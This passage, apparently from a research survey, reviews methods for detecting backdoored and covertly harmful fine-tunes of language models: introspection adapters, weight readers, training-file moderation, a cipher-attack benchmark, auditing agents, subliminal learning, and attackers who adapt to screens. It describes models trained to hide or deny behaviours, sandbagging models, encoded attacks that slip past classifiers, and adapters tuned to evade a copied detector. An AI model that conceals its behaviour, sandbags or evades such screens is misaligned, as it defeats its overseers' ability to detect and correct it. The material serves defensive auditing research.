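The main test used fine-tunes that each mentioned a particular topic, such as basketball, only if a message began with a particular three-digit code. The reporting adapter was trained on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested on 100 others with new topics. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3 4B, the adapter averaged 4.76. Asking the fine-tune the same question without the adapter averaged 1.21, and guessing the topic from its replies to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. When given the secret code, the 20-question method did about as well as the adapter. The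 adapter still scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger that was not in its training data.

These numbers are impressive, but the task is narrow. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to recover the headline behind a set of news stories, and it scored 4.22 on that task. The headline adapter scored 1.22 on the hidden-topic fine-tunes, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news fine-tunes. Each adapter did roughly as well as no adapter on the kind of change it wasn't trained on.

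The method also could not recover triggers. When they retrained the adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of five models, where random guessing would get about one in a thousand. Their guess is that a model can store a test for the trigger without storing the trigger in readable form. Similarly, someone reading a program that compares a scrambled version of its input with a stored value can see what the program does on a match, but not which input matches. If they are right, an auditor may be able to learn what a fine-tuned model's hidden habit is without learning what triggers it.

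### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, scaled this approach to Llama 3.3 70B and trained on many more kinds of behaviour. Some training of this kind seems necessary at that size. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and a fine-tune with a known secret objective 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and trained habits. It concludes that plain self-reports from this model are often too error-prone for real audits.

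Shenoy and colleagues built 682 fine-tunes in eight categories. Some had backdoors, some had harmless quirks such as bringing up tidal pools, and others gave dangerous advice while playing a role. Each came with a first-person description of its behaviour. They then trained a single adapter A across these fine-tunes to minimise

L(A) = −E[ log p(y | x; M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A) ]

Here x is a general question about unusual behaviour, y is a correct description, Δᵢ is the weight change of the i-th fine-tune, and ⊕ means applying a change to the model. E is the average over fine-tunes and questions. Training adjusts only A. The questions are much the same for every fine-tune but the correct descriptions differ, so to lower the loss, A has to use what Δᵢ changed.

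A model trained this way learns to give confident descriptions, whether or not they are true. The next stage tries to correct this with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Shenoy and colleagues sampled reports about fine-tunes they had held back, and a language model scored each report's accuracy from 1 to 10. In each pair, the preferred report had to score at least 7 and the rejected one at least 2 points lower. They also added pairs in which the true description was preferred over a description of an unrelated behaviour. This stage improved accuracy on familiar categories and on new models.

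The adapter seems to bring out information that is already easy to reach inside the fine-tuned model. On Qwen3 14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer did 69% as well as a rank-16 adapter in every layer. Accuracy also rose with model size, from 38% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77% at 14 billion on held-out fine-tunes from the training categories. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

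### How well introspection adapters detect hidden behaviour

The main test is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country's interests, and has been trained not to admit it. Each behaviour appears in four models, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training against confession. An AI agent investigates each model with a given set of tools and submits 10 guesses, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour were harder to audit than models trained on synthetic documents about it.

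With the introspection adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time. The next-best tool, which works only through the model's text, reached 53%, and the best of the earlier white-box tools, which look at a model's internals, reached 44%. The six-point gain over the next-best tool is useful but modest, given that the adapter needs hundreds of specially made fine-tunes. Shenoy and colleagues also checked the adapter's answers without the agent and found at least one correct report for 50 of the 56 models.

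Neither figure comes with a false positive rate, because every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour. An auditor who accepts any of 10 guesses, or any one of many answers, would also accuse clean models. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their false positive rate is high. The adapter tends to report behaviours from its training set even on models that lack them, most often on the unmodified base model.

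Another of their experiments suggests that the adapter's reports depend partly on its own training data. Adapters whose training included a category of benign role-play reported the hidden trait in a group of misaligned AuditBench models 25.6% of the time on average, compared with 40.5% for adapters trained without that category and tested on the same models. A defender could presumably change the training data to shift the balance between missed behaviours and false accusations, but would need a good collection of benign fine-tunes to measure that balance.

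Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on nine models fine-tuned on encoded data, the kind that *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* benchmarks. These models answer harmful requests in encoded form but behave normally in plain text. A summarising program reduced the adapter's answers to five guesses per model. Over five runs per model, the average success rate was 57.8% (26 of 45 runs), and seven of the nine models were detected at least once. The adapter's answers described compliance with harmful requests but never mentioned the encoding. That may be enough for a provider to hold back a fine-tune, but the provider would first need to know how often the five guesses about an ordinary customer's model include the same claim, especially since benign fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

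The result was more mixed for a model with many related habits. It had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training, in 52 known ways. The adapter brought out 16 of these behaviours in 100 questions, compared with 2 without it. But the answers never stated the aim that connects them, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

The last test concerned sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The UK AI Security Institute had made two sandbagging models for a detection exercise in which ten methods failed. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' responses reported some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that don't sandbag. A single report roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. If one model in a thousand sandbags, one report raises the chance that a given model does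 so to only about 0.2%. Asking the same model again adds less evidence, because its answers tend to repeat the same mistake.

Even this difference calls for caution, because it rests on two models and the reports did not match the specific ways they sandbagged. For this comparison, Shenoy and colleagues also used a different adapter, whose training set included sandbagging models, after finding that it improved results on these two. The comparison group was made up of misaligned models rather than benign ones.

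Later work found the method less consistent than the averages suggest. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applied introspection adapters to seven hidden behaviours and a control. Success ranged from almost perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the model had been fine-tuned. In the settings where almost no reports were correct, more than 95% of responses described wrong behaviours. The paper's alternative trains a separate reporting adapter for each audited model and roughly halves the rate of false reports. But it needs the fine-tuning data, so it is mainly useful to providers.

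### Giving the weight change to a separate reader

With an introspection adapter, the suspect model writes its own report. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) instead train one complete model, the Reader, to describe other models' weight changes. The Reader starts as a copy of the base model, Qwen3 14B, so each number in a weight change corresponds to one of the Reader's weights. For each training example, they add a frozen weight change to the Reader and ask a question that contains no hint of the subject. Training adjusts the Reader to maximise the probability of the correct description, and the weight change is removed before the next example.

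A quarter of the training examples are controls. Half of these add no weight change and half add random noise, and the correct answer for both is that nothing has been learned. The controls address the invented reports that Chen and colleagues criticise in earlier methods. They may not be enough for screening, though, because random noise looks quite unlike the result of training. A defender mostly needs the Reader to avoid false alarms on benign fine-tunes, which do contain something learned.

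The results are much weaker than those for introspection adapters. The Reader was tested on weight changes it had not been trained on. Within 100 attempts, it correctly described 2% of the changes that added a fact and 16% of those that added a behaviour. An auditor would also have to work out which of the 100 descriptions was right. Chen and colleagues had checked that the weight changes worked, so failed training does not explain the misses.

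The Reader gets some information from the weights. Its loss on the true description was 0.1255 lower per token (in natural-log units) with the correct weight change than with another of the same type, which makes each token about 13% more likely on average. That is far too little to generate the description unaided. The scores can't be compared directly with the 59% on AuditBench, because this experiment used a smaller model and different targets, and no agent helped with the investigation.

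*LoRAcles*, by De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026), goes further in separating the reader from the model being examined. Its readers take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them, so the fine-tuned model never runs. According to the model card for one version, *LoRAcle*, the software compresses the weight change into "direction tokens" and inserts these into the activations of a base model, roughly as if they were words in a prompt. The training examples are easy to make because each pairs an adapter trained on a small set of documents with questions about those documents.

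De Schamphelaere and colleagues claim the best results yet on AuditBench, so 59% may no longer be the record. The card for a research version, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, gives 48.2%, but it counts a model as solved if any of six answers is right, which is a different test from giving an investigating agent 10 guesses. According to the card, describing the target behaviours more loosely also inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5, more than the gaps between most of the tools compared on this benchmark. If the claim holds up, a method can describe sophisticated hidden behaviours without running the suspect model, which would matter a good deal for weight screens.

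### Recovering the document behind an adapter

In *From LoRA to Language* (November 2026), Swadha, Shekar and colleagues make a more direct comparison between reading weights and running them. They study adapters made from skill documents, which are written instructions that teach a model to handle a type of task, and try to reconstruct each document from its adapter. They score a reconstruction by the share of the original's key instructions it contains, and they repeat each test with an adapter made from a different document. If the score stays the same with the wrong adapter, the method isn't using the adapter.

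In that control, one of their own methods recovered almost as many instructions with the wrong adapter (22.5%) as with the right one (22.7%). The method turned the weights into a learned prompt for a writing model, which also received keywords and likely instructions extracted from the adapter by other means. They estimated that the learned prompt carried about one bit of information per 1,000-token document, while identifying one of the 11,000 training documents would take more than 13 bits.

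Simpler ways of reading the weights did better. A trained encoder picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters. A writer working from the extracted keywords and instructions recovered 22.3%, but only 1.6% with the wrong adapter. Running the adapter roughly doubled the 22.3%. A small writer trained on top of the adapted model recovered 39% to 44%, but under 2% with the wrong adapter.

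The result most relevant to a defender is that the trained writers failed on adapters that had not been trained to store text. The other adapters in these tests came from a process designed to turn documents into weights, and in many cases that process had trained them to store the text. Swadha and colleagues made another set by training only on answers that followed a document, without the document itself. The trained writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions from these, less than the 8% they scored with the wrong adapter. Yet these adapters did carry the skill, since attaching one gave about half the improvement that the original document gave on tasks that depended on that skill. Most harmful fine-tunes probably resemble this second set, because an attacker has no reason to train a model to recite its instructions.

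For such adapters, Swadha and colleagues tried an AI agent that runs the base model and the adapted model side by side and records where they differ. In one experiment, the adapters had learned to add a pointless step when playing a text-based household game, such as checking the inventory just before winning. The agent identified the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never gave a wrong one. But those habits appeared in more than 85% of games, and a backdoor with a rare trigger would give the agent no difference to record.

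They also looked for the rules in the weights. Translating the singular directions of ΔW into words did not work, because the rule's word ranked just as high for an adapter that had never learned the rule. When they instead compared the activations of the base and adapted models, the rule's word ranked first in a middle-to-late layer for each of the two rules, and far down the list for the other adapters. They chose the layer after seeing the results, so this shows that the trace exists, but not that an auditor could have found it.

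### What each method runs and what it trusts

| Method | What runs | What the defender has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of Zhong and Raghunathan | The fine-tune, on live traffic | Base model's weights, and a sample of traffic without triggers |
| Reporting adapter of Goel and colleagues | The fine-tune with the adapter attached | Base model, and thousands of labelled fine-tunes |
| Introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues | The fine-tune with the adapter attached | Base model, and hundreds of labelled fine-tunes |
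| Reader of Chen and colleagues | A separate model with the weight change added | Base model, and thousands of labelled weight changes |
| *LoRAcles* | A separate model that takes the weights as input | Base model, and adapters trained on known documents |
| Weight-only writers of Swadha and colleagues | A separate writing model | Base model, and adapters with known documents |
| Agent of Swadha and colleagues | Base and adapted models, side by side | Base model |

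Everything in the table depends on the base model. If a harmful behaviour was already there before fine-tuning, ΔW may contain no trace of it. Shenoy and colleagues tested a version of this problem by planting two AuditBench behaviours in the model before training the introspection adapter on top. The adapter reported them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours were added afterwards. Zhong and Raghunathan tried to avoid needing a base model by taking directions from the fine-tuned model's full weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

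Another weakness of the reporting adapters is that the suspect model generates the report. AuditBench covers part of this risk because its models were trained not to confess. But that training targeted direct questions, so the results do not show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about introspection adapters and trained against them. A separate reader keeps the suspect's other weights out of the process, but a weight-side attacker could test a model against a published reader before uploading it, as with any published screen.

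## Experiments on encoded and individually harmless training data

A provider that trains models for customers can check the training file as well as the finished weights. Checking the file works well if it contains openly harmful text, but much less well if every example looks harmless on its own. Researchers have built attacks that exploit this weakness and defences that address it.

### How providers check a training file

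The standard tool is a moderation classifier, a model that labels harmful text. OpenAI gives developers free access to one. It is based on GPT-4o and produces calibrated scores, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the texts that score 0.8 for violence are violent. For each input, the classifier returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*.

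A data screen can run a classifier like this on every example and limit how many flags it will tolerate. Write s(zᵢ) for the score of example i, τ for the score above which an example counts as harmful, and k for the number of harmful examples allowed. The provider rejects the file if

(number of examples with s(zᵢ) > τ) > k

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* describes this as current practice among providers, though the companies publish few details. Microsoft's data check covers four types of harm and runs inside the customer's private workspace. The check stores only the verdict on whether the model is deployable, not the training data. This is good for customers' privacy, but it leaves no training data from the check for an investigator who later wants to compare suspicious files.

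OpenAI's current fine-tuning guide describes tests of the finished model and doesn't mention a check on training data, though one seems to exist, or to have existed. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a message rejecting a file for containing "too many examples" that violate policy. The public classifier had flagged none of the examples. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, OpenAI was using a different or stricter check on training files than the one it offers to the public. An attacker then couldn't learn whether a file would pass just by running it through the public classifier. The message also gives another possible reason for rejection, that the file is meant to make the model produce forbidden outputs, so the check may consider more than the text of each example.

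The public classifier does badly on attacks designed to avoid it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran it on the data for eight malicious fine-tunes, and it flagged nothing in most of the files. The two files with the most flags drew on HelpSteer, a public dataset for training assistants. But the classifier flags 10.75% of HelpSteer itself, including a harmless passage about the fear of death. One of the two files was 99% HelpSteer examples and 1% malicious ones, and the classifier flagged none of the malicious ones.

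Egler and colleagues also used HelpSteer on its own as one of their benign datasets. A provider that rejected any file with more than 5% flagged examples would therefore reject HelpSteer and accept most of the attack datasets. Lowering the limit would not help, because most of the attack datasets have no flagged examples.

### Why a pointwise screen misses properties of the whole file

A pointwise screen judges each training example separately, so it will pass any file in which every example passes, whatever the examples teach in combination.

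Suppose a shop fine-tunes an assistant on 1,000 answers to customers' questions. Each answer is polite and accurate, but every answer that compares two brands recommends the same brand. Nobody would object to a single answer, because the bias only shows across many of them, and the fine-tuned model will probably learn it. A screen could detect the bias by counting recommendations per brand, but only if its designer had thought to count them. There is no general list of patterns to check, and a person who reads a sample of the file may also miss the bias.

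A classifier can also fail because it can't interpret the data it screens. Its knowledge is fixed before the file arrives, whereas the model being trained can learn from some examples how to interpret others. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports that covert malicious fine-tuning, an attack Halawi, Wei and colleagues published in 2024, got encoded harmful data past moderation.

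The two failures call for different remedies. A reader who works out the encoding can find the harm in individual encoded examples, but detecting a pattern spread across the file requires examining examples together.

### Testing monitors on encoded attacks

The same paper introduces the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), which tests defences against encoded attacks. The fine-tunes all start from Llama 3.1 70B. Six are benign: two are trained for general conversation and instruction-following, two to answer questions about proteins, and two on a larger model's answers or a general-knowledge test. The benchmark also includes 57 smaller benign fine-tunes, one for each subject in that test.

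Seven attack fine-tunes each use a different encoding. The developers trained their own detector on four of the encodings and held out three for testing. Two of the held-out encodings are related to ones used in training. The third comes from a family absent from training, although it works on broadly the same principle as some of the training encodings.

CIFR covers only encodings that one open model from 2024 could learn. An 8-billion-parameter version of the same model was too poor at working in encoded text for these attacks to succeed, and the gap between encoded and plain performance narrowed as model size grew. The developers dropped two stronger encodings because even the 70B model could not use them. They expect later models to manage more sophisticated ones, so a defence that covers the current encodings may need to be extended regularly.

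The benchmark compares four monitors that check inputs as users send them. One is OpenAI's moderation classifier. Another is a 2024 version of Claude Sonnet, which the attacker could not fine-tune and which is instructed to check for encoded messages. In the self-reflection method, the fine-tune itself classifies inputs as harmful or harmless. Its obvious weakness is that the attacker chose its training data, but it can at least decode the inputs.

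The fourth monitor is a linear probe. When the fine-tune processes an input, each layer produces a long list of activations at every token. The probe takes the list h at the last token in layer 32 and, in the usual form of such a classifier, computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w holds one learned weight for each activation, b is a learned constant, and p is the estimated probability that the input is harmful. Training changes only w and b, not the model. It places a flat boundary in the space of activations, with harmful inputs on one side, so it can succeed only if the model already represents harmful and harmless inputs differently. There is good reason to expect that it does, because the fine-tuned model has to recover the meaning of an encoded request to answer it, even though the encoding hides that meaning from an outside reader.

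A provider needs a probe that works on customers' future fine-tunes, so the developers trained a single probe on activations from four benign fine-tunes and four attacks. Most of the middle layers gave similar results.

| Monitor | Benign fine-tunes | Four encodings used to train the probe | Held out, related to two in training | Held out, related to one in training | Held out, unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
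| Moderation classifier | 66% to 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 83% to 99.7% | 46% to 100% | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| Self-reflection | 86% to 99.9% | 87% to 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Linear probe | 99.6% to 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The figures measure accuracy on individual inputs. The paper claims the probe is over 99% accurate, which is true of the average over the seven encodings (99.4%) but not of every encoding. Oddly, accuracy was lowest, at 96.8%, on an encoding closely related to two in the training set.

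Claude Sonnet detected every input in five of the encodings. It did badly only on the two that look like ordinary writing, where it detected 46% and 81% of inputs. Scrambled text is easy to notice if you have been told to look for it, so the probe's advantage is on text that doesn't look suspicious to an outside reader.

The probe's false positive rate is less clear. The paper calls it "low to moderate", which sounds worse than the 99.6% to 100% accuracy in the table. The tests on benign fine-tunes mix openly harmful requests with ordinary ones, so the accuracy figures don't show what share of ordinary inputs the probe flags. As with Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, the rate is per input, not per fine-tune, so it has to be very low for a busy service.

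It is also unclear whether the probe detects harm. The benchmark tests the attack fine-tunes only on encoded harmful requests and does not define harmless uses of those models. It gives the benign fine-tunes plain text. Every encoded input in the training and test data is therefore harmful, so a probe that only recognised encoded text would score perfectly on all seven encodings.

The developers found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on encoded text, and that adding one family of encodings to its training data improved it dramatically. They conclude that the probe learns a concept of harm that doesn't depend on the encoding, but the same result would follow if it had learned to treat encoded text as a sign of harm. The same ambiguity affects another experiment, in which they fitted a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, fitted a new probe to what remained,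 and repeated this for 500 directions. Performance was nearly intact for the first 100 or so and stayed above chance until about 300. They argue that harm is spread over many directions, which may well be true, but the probes could also have been using the many other differences between encoded and plain text.

A benchmark could easily add harmless encoded requests, which would settle whether a screen detects harm or only encoding. A provider might accept a screen that detects only encoding, because few honest customers want a model that converses in encoded text. However, some honest customers work in specialist notation, and the false alarms would affect them.

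The advantage of a probe on live inputs over any audit before deployment is that the provider does not have to guess the encoding, because the attacker has to send an encoded request to misuse the model. However, the model is already in service by then. Introspection adapters can run before deployment, and they identified seven of nine models fine-tuned on encoded data at least once each.

The probe has not been tested against attackers who adapt to it. The developers also did not test it on attacks, described by Davies, Winsor and colleagues in 2025, in which the model's outputs are also harmless text and the information is encoded in innocuous variations of wording. A probe trained to detect harmful content may find none in these attacks.

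### An agent that reads the data and questions the model

Egler and colleagues combine a data screen with a behavioural audit. Their auditor is Claude Sonnet 4, a language model with no special training for the job. It works as an agent, choosing a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. It has access to the training data, the base model and the fine-tune. When it has enough evidence, it writes a report and gives the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10.

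The agent has six tools:

- a viewer that shows one training example at a time
- a summariser that sends the whole file to another model in chunks and reports suspicious examples
- a query tool that puts the same question to the base model and the fine-tune
- a safety benchmark of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories
- a tailored version of that benchmark, in which the agent can change the format of the requests and the standing instructions to the model
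- a Python interpreter, useful mainly for encoding and decoding text

The tests used eight malicious and five benign fine-tunes of OpenAI models. Two of the malicious models comply with harmful requests when given particular standing instructions, two were trained on encoded data, and one was trained on ordinary data with a small share of malicious examples mixed in. Another learned to write insecure code, which can also make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, and a seventh writes insecure code only after a trigger. The last was trained through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another's traits from harmless-looking data the other generated. The benign models were each trained on a different dataset: two general assistant datasets, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code presented as educational.

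For each set of tools, the agent audited every fine-tune 20 times, which makes 160 audits of malicious fine-tunes and 100 of benign ones.

| Tools | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Queries | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Data viewer | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Viewer and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
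| Viewer, queries, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Viewer, queries, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Viewer, queries, summariser | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Viewer, queries, tailored benchmark, summariser | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the agent detected 19.4% with the safety benchmark alone, 23.1% with the data alone and 56.2% with everything.

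Questioning the models without seeing their training data was only slightly better than chance at detecting malicious fine-tunes, with an AUROC of 0.563. Many of these fine-tunes, like backdoored models in general, misbehave only when a request is in a particular form. Providers' tests have the same problem if they use a fixed set of requests. All eight of these models were trained through OpenAI's service and got past the safeguards in place at the time.

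The training file removes most of the guesswork from an audit, because an attacker who wants the fine-tune to respond to a trigger has to include examples of it, which the auditor can read and try out. With encoded data, the agent worked out the encoding from a few examples and sent both models a harmful request in that form. The base model could not interpret the request, but the fine-tune answered it, and the agent decoded the answer. The base model served as a control, since behaviour that appears only in the fine-tune must come from the fine-tuning.

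This also explains why the tailored benchmark was much more useful than the standard one. Both contain the same 330 harmful requests, but the tailored version lets the agent convert them all to the form it found in the data. At zero false positives, switching to the tailored version raised detection from 1.9% to 45.3%. The agent had more trouble with the encoding that resembles ordinary writing, as Claude Sonnet did in CIFR.

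The viewer has an obvious limit when malicious examples are rare. If 1% of a large file is malicious, an agent that opens 20 examples at random has about an 18% chance of seeing even one of them:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

If 1% of the training examples are malicious, an auditor that samples at random would need to open about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. The summariser avoids this problem by reading the whole dataset, and Egler and colleagues credit it with detecting the fine-tune that contained 1% malicious data. Its performance is still limited by the model that reads the chunks, in this case Claude 3 Haiku, which is small and fairly old.

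### How much depends on one benign audit

With only 100 benign audits for each set of tools, a false positive rate of 1% means one audit, so a single audit can greatly change the measured detection rate. In the bottom two rows of the table, detection at a 1% false positive rate is 4.2% without Python and 56.2% with it. At a 5% false positive rate, detection is nearly equal for the two sets of tools, at 59.5% and 60.1%, and their AUROCs are the same. Python is therefore unlikely to have made the agent much better at detecting attacks. More likely, slightly fewer benign audits happened to get a very high score when the agent had Python.

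The scale makes this worse because, if scores are whole numbers, there are only a few possible thresholds. With all the tools, a threshold of 9 gives the 1% false positive rate and 56.2% detection. Zero false positives requires a threshold of 10, which reduces detection to 6.2%. If one more benign audit had scored 9, a strict 1% limit would also have required a threshold of 10. Some reported rates, such as 4.2%, don't match any whole number of audits out of 160, which suggests interpolation between thresholds.

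The combination of viewer, queries and tailored benchmark looks safer than the full set. It has the highest AUROC, and its detection rate stays between 45% and 58% at false positive rates from 0% to 5%.

Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false positive would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. But they aren't independent, because they cover only five models, each audited 20 times. Repeating an audit shows how much the agent's verdict varies on one model, but not how often the agent would flag other customers' models. If the agent always flagged some type of benign fine-tune that made up 10% of the total, a random sample of five would include none of that type 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The detection rate has a similar limitation, since it comes from eight attacks that Egler and colleagues chose.

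Some of the variation between audits is avoidable. A "super-agent" reads the reports of ten separate audits, can open the full transcripts, investigates further and gives a final score. With only the viewer and queries, it detected 49.4% of malicious fine-tunes at zero false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. At 5% false positives the gap was much smaller, with detection rates of 55.8% and 40.4%. The main benefit therefore seems to be fewer stray high scores on benign models. No arrangement detected much more than 60% at 5% false positives, so some attacks probably escape most of the time however often the agent repeats the audit.

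An audit with the viewer and queries took about 24 turns and cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tune. Ten audits and a final review might cost a little over $10. Human attention is probably scarcer than money, since most alarms would still be false if malicious fine-tunes are rare. The agent's alarms are at least easier to check than a score from a weight screen, because each comes with a report and a transcript. A reviewer can see whether the fine-tune answered a harmful request that the base model refused.

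A newer auditor might do better. When auditors had only the viewer and queries, OpenAI's o3 had a detection rate of 16.6% at 1% false positives, against 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, and Qwen 2.5 72B was worse at eliciting harmful behavior from the malicious models. All three models are now more than a year old. A provider would also need an auditor with permission to handle harmful text. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet because the safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to work with some of the material. The text may also come from an attacker trying to mislead the auditor, a risk that Egler and colleagues explored only briefly.

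### Subliminal learning

The agent's lowest detection rate was on subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, which comes from Cloud and colleagues (2025). The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes acquires the obsession, and may respond with "Purrfect!" even when nobody has asked for its favourite animal.

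Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also in the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. Another group found it in Gemma 3 4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains models. If the effect is an artifact of LoRA, as the title claims, a provider could reduce the risk by changing its training method, which would be much easier than detecting the trait in the data.

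Subliminal data is harder to screen than encoded data because it contains no message to recover. The numbers don't encode anything about cats, so neither a classifier reading each example nor a careful person reading the whole file finds anything. The auditing agent also loses its main advantage, because it can't use the data to decide what to ask the fine-tuned model. It can still run general tests, but those work only if the trait happens to show up in them.

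In the version that Egler and colleagues tested, a misaligned teacher generated the numbers. When the agent did flag the fine-tune, it was often because it misread the evidence. The training prompts repeatedly ask for only numbers, and the agent suspected that this wording was meant to bypass the model's refusals. It reused the wording in harmful requests and got harmful answers. Egler and colleagues point out that the original researchers had elicited the misalignment in a similar way, so the guess was useful. But an agent that relies on odd wording in the prompts would presumably have less evidence if the prompts were unremarkable.

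They consider subliminal learning a less likely route for attackers, since it may require a misaligned teacher with the same architecture as the student. For a proprietary model, the attacker would probably have to get that teacher from the same provider, which gives the provider an earlier chance to catch it. The experiment is still useful as a limiting case for data screens, because if a training file can change a model in ways that no reader of the file can see, finding nothing harmful in the file doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model is safe.

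### False alarms on fine-tunes with weakened refusals

Some of the agent's high scores for benign fine-tunes reflect real flaws. The Kashmiri fine-tune occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, one of the general assistant datasets, can also weaken a model's safeguards. The educational code model could supply working exploits. The customer's purpose was innocent in each case, but a provider might reasonably hesitate to deploy the model.

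The measured false positive rate depends heavily on whether such alarms count as errors, because each benign model accounts for 20 of the 100 benign audits.

Other alarms were more obvious mistakes. The agent gave the protein model high scores because it misclassified its training data as false medical information. A specialist could have corrected this quickly, which suggests that providers should let customers explain unusual data before rejecting a model.

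Better tools do not necessarily reduce these errors. With more ways to question a fine-tune, the agent found more of the small weaknesses in benign models and raised their risk scores. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model too. It is therefore more useful to measure how much more readily the fine-tune produces harmful answers than the base model does under the same questioning. The agent could measure this directly because it has access to both models, but it is told to give one overall risk score, which mixes the damage done by fine-tuning with weaknesses the base model already had.

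## Tests in which the attacker knows the screen

The eight malicious fine-tunes used to test the auditing agent were versions of published attacks, and none was designed to evade it. The same was true of most of the backdoored adapters in the weight-screen studies. An adaptive attacker would instead look for a fine-tune that the screen misses.

### The worst-case detection rate

Suppose a defender accepts a false positive rate F, say 1%, and sets the threshold to match. Let H be the set of all fine-tunes that keep the harmful behaviour, and let D(m, F) be the chance that the screen flags a particular fine-tune m. The worst-case detection rate is

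D*(F) = min D(m, F), taken over every m in H

Testers have to define what counts as keeping the behaviour, because otherwise an attacker could succeed by getting a harmless adapter past the screen. For a backdoor, a reasonable condition might be that it works on at least 90% of triggered inputs and that the adapter still does its advertised job.

A published test covers only a small set T of fine-tunes from H. The minimum over T can't be lower than the minimum over H, and the average over T can't be lower than its minimum:

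D*(F) ≤ minimum over T ≤ average over T

The detection rate in a paper's abstract is usually an average over the attacks tested, so it is an upper bound on the worst case. If a screen always catches nine of ten attacks and catches the tenth 20% of the time, its average is 92%. An attacker who can choose will use the tenth, so 20% is the more useful number, and an untested attack may evade the screen even more often.

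A larger test set helps much less in estimating how often the screen will catch backdoored adapters than in estimating its false positive rate. A thousand benign adapters from a hub give a good estimate of how often the screen will flag the next benign one. But the attacker can choose how to make a backdoored adapter, so testing a thousand made by one method gives a good estimate of the detection rate for that method only.

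The worst case is a harsh standard if taken literally. A weight screen gives the same adapter the same score every time, so D(m, F) is either 0 or 1, and one evasive fine-tune brings D* to zero. Such a fine-tune probably exists for most practical screens. A more informative test measures how low an attacker with a stated amount of access, knowledge and computing can push the detection rate.

The number of attempts matters as well. Egler and colleagues measured an average detection rate of 56.2% for their agent at a 1% false positive rate. If that were the rate for one attack and each audit were independent, an attacker with three attempts would get through at least once with probability

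1 − 0.562³ ≈ 0.82

A provider can reduce this by closing an account after its first alarm, but then it also closes the accounts of honest customers who set off false alarms.

Research on image classifiers has already faced this problem. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and by 2018 researchers had published many defences that stopped the standard ways of finding such changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine of these defences that year and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. These seven disrupted the calculation that standard attacks use to search for the changes, but the changes still existed. Attacks that took this into account defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. An attack can therefore fail because it searched poorly rather than because the defence works, and it is hard to tell which from the result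 alone.

### Developers who attacked their own screens

Sun and colleagues tested their classifier against an attacker who could build a copy of it from the same training data and settings. Adding random noise to a backdoored adapter never got it past the real classifier, even when the noise was strong enough to damage the adapter. Changes chosen with the help of the copy got up to 34% of the adapters past the classifier with little harm to the backdoor. Higher pass rates came with greater harm to the backdoor.

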